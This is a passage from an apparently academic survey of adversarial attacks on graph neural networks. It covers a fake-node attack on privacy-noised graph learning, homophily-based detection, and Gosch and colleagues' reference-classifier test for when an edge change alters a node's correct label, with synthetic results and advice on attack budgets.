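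*Devil's Hand* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) attacks a system in which users add random noise to their own features before sending them to a server. The attacker creates fake users, gives their features the most extreme values the noise could produce, and connects one fake user to each target. The attacker also links fake users to each other just often enough to keep the graph's average degree the same.

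The attack reduced a GCN's accuracy on target nodes in Cora from 84.2 to 66.1 per cent when targets made up 9 per cent of the nodes. He and colleagues compared edge-centric and node-centric homophily before and after the attack on six graphs and found no significant deviation in either. They attribute this to the small scale of the changes. The noise may be another reason, because genuine neighbours may look almost as dissimilar as false ones if the server calculates similarity from the noisy features it receives.

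These checks show that a strong attack can leave the homophily distribution nearly unchanged. They are weaker evidence about rewiring, because both attackers added nodes and could connect edges to them, which a rewiring attacker could not do.

### When the correct label changes too

The tests described so far measure whether the altered graph looks ordinary. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues object that a change can look small and still alter what the graph implies about the target. If a paper that cites one other paper gains three false citations to another field, most of its citations now point to that field. If the classifier then changes its prediction, the new prediction may be correct for the altered graph.

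An attacker can preserve a statistic and still rewire most of the graph. For example, repeatedly swapping endpoints between random pairs of edges could replace almost every original edge without changing any node's degree.

Gosch and colleagues therefore compare the model under attack with a reference classifier, which represents the best conclusion anyone could draw from the graph. They count a change as adversarial only if three conditions hold:

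1. The model and the reference classifier agree on the target's class before the change.
2. The reference classifier gives the same class after the change.
3. The model gives a different one.

If instead the reference classifier changes its answer and the model does not, they call the model over-robust.

They generated random graphs with two equally likely classes, so that the best possible classifier is known and can serve as a reference. Two nodes share an edge with probability $p_{\text{in}} = 0.63$ per cent if they belong to the same class and $p_{\text{out}} = 0.15$ per cent if they don't. With 1,000 nodes, this gives roughly as many same-class and inter-class edges per node as in Cora. The features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution, and $K$ is the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations.

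Because these probabilities are known, so is the best classifier. It chooses the class that is more likely given the features, the edges and the known labels of the other nodes. If the target has $n_A$ neighbours in class A and $n_B$ in class B, the log-odds in favour of A are approximately

$$(n_A - n_B)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{out}}} + \text{evidence from the target's features}.$$

Each neighbour shifts the log-odds by $\ln 4.2 \approx 1.44$ toward its own class. The features contribute $K^2/2$ on average for a node in class A. For a target with three neighbours in A, one in B and average features at $K = 1.5$, the log-odds of class A are $2 \cdot 1.44 + 1.13 \approx 4.0$. Adding three edges to class B lowers them to about $-0.3$, so B becomes the more likely class. Rewiring two edges from A to B instead lowers them to about $-1.7$.

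The formula contains the new neighbours' labels but not their features, so connecting the target to very similar nodes of class B changes its correct class as quickly as connecting it to very different ones. Choosing natural-looking endpoints therefore does not keep an attack within the limits Gosch and colleagues propose.

The next table shows how often a target's most likely class changed when it was connected to the most similar nodes of the other class. The first two rows give the best possible accuracy on the clean graph. All values are percentages.

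| | $K = 0.5$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 3$ | $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from features only | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Accuracy from features and edges | 90.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| Class changed: 1 edge added | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Class changed: 2 edges added | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Class changed: 4 edges added | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
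| Class changed: as many as the target had | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Class changed: two more than the target had | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

On graphs where edges matter for classification, an attack with a budget equal to the target's degree changes the correct class of many nodes. Attack papers often use budgets of this size, so on such graphs some of an attack's measured successes would be cases where the model was right to change its prediction.

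GNNs often failed to change their predictions when they should have. At $K = 0.5$, with as many added edges as the target already had, 30.3 per cent of a GCN's measured robustness lay beyond the point where the correct class had changed. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which uses the known labels directly, lowered this share to 20.9 per cent. With Nettack instead of the similar-node attack, the GCN's share was 11.4 per cent. Correcting for this excess robustness left the ranking of models by robustness consistent for strong attacks, but could change it significantly for weak ones.

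How much the objection matters depends on what the label means. A paper's topic comes from its text, so false citations do not change it. A fraudster whose false links make "honest" the most reasonable classification has still deceived the system, even if no better model could have avoided the error. Gosch and colleagues' definition is suited to judging whether a model is at fault, but it leaves out some attacks that a defender would want to stop.

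### Why the test is hard to repeat on real graphs

Nobody knows the probabilities that produced Cora's citations, so no classifier can be proven to be the best for it. A researcher could use a model fitted to the graph as the reference, but any error in the model would move the point at which the correct class appears to change. Jo and colleagues also consider the extension to real graphs difficult.

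Gosch and colleagues instead looked for indirect signs of over-robustness in Cora-ML. They connected each target to similar nodes from a single other class until a GCN changed its prediction. Most predictions stayed the same even after the target gained more edges than it had originally, often several times as many. For half of the nodes with one edge, the prediction stayed the same after more than ten edges were added. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the GCN is over-robust for the most resistant quarter of nodes, but they cannot confirm it without a reference classifier.

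The same figures show how weak an attack can be if it selects endpoints only by similarity and class. A top-k attack that also tests its candidates on a surrogate model should need fewer edges.

A simple precaution is to keep the budget small relative to the target's degree. Foth and colleagues call a budget small to moderate if it changes at most half as many edges as the target has neighbours. They warn that changing more edges than the target has neighbours carries a high risk of altering its correct class. For a node with four edges, the half-degree limit allows two single changes or one rewiring.
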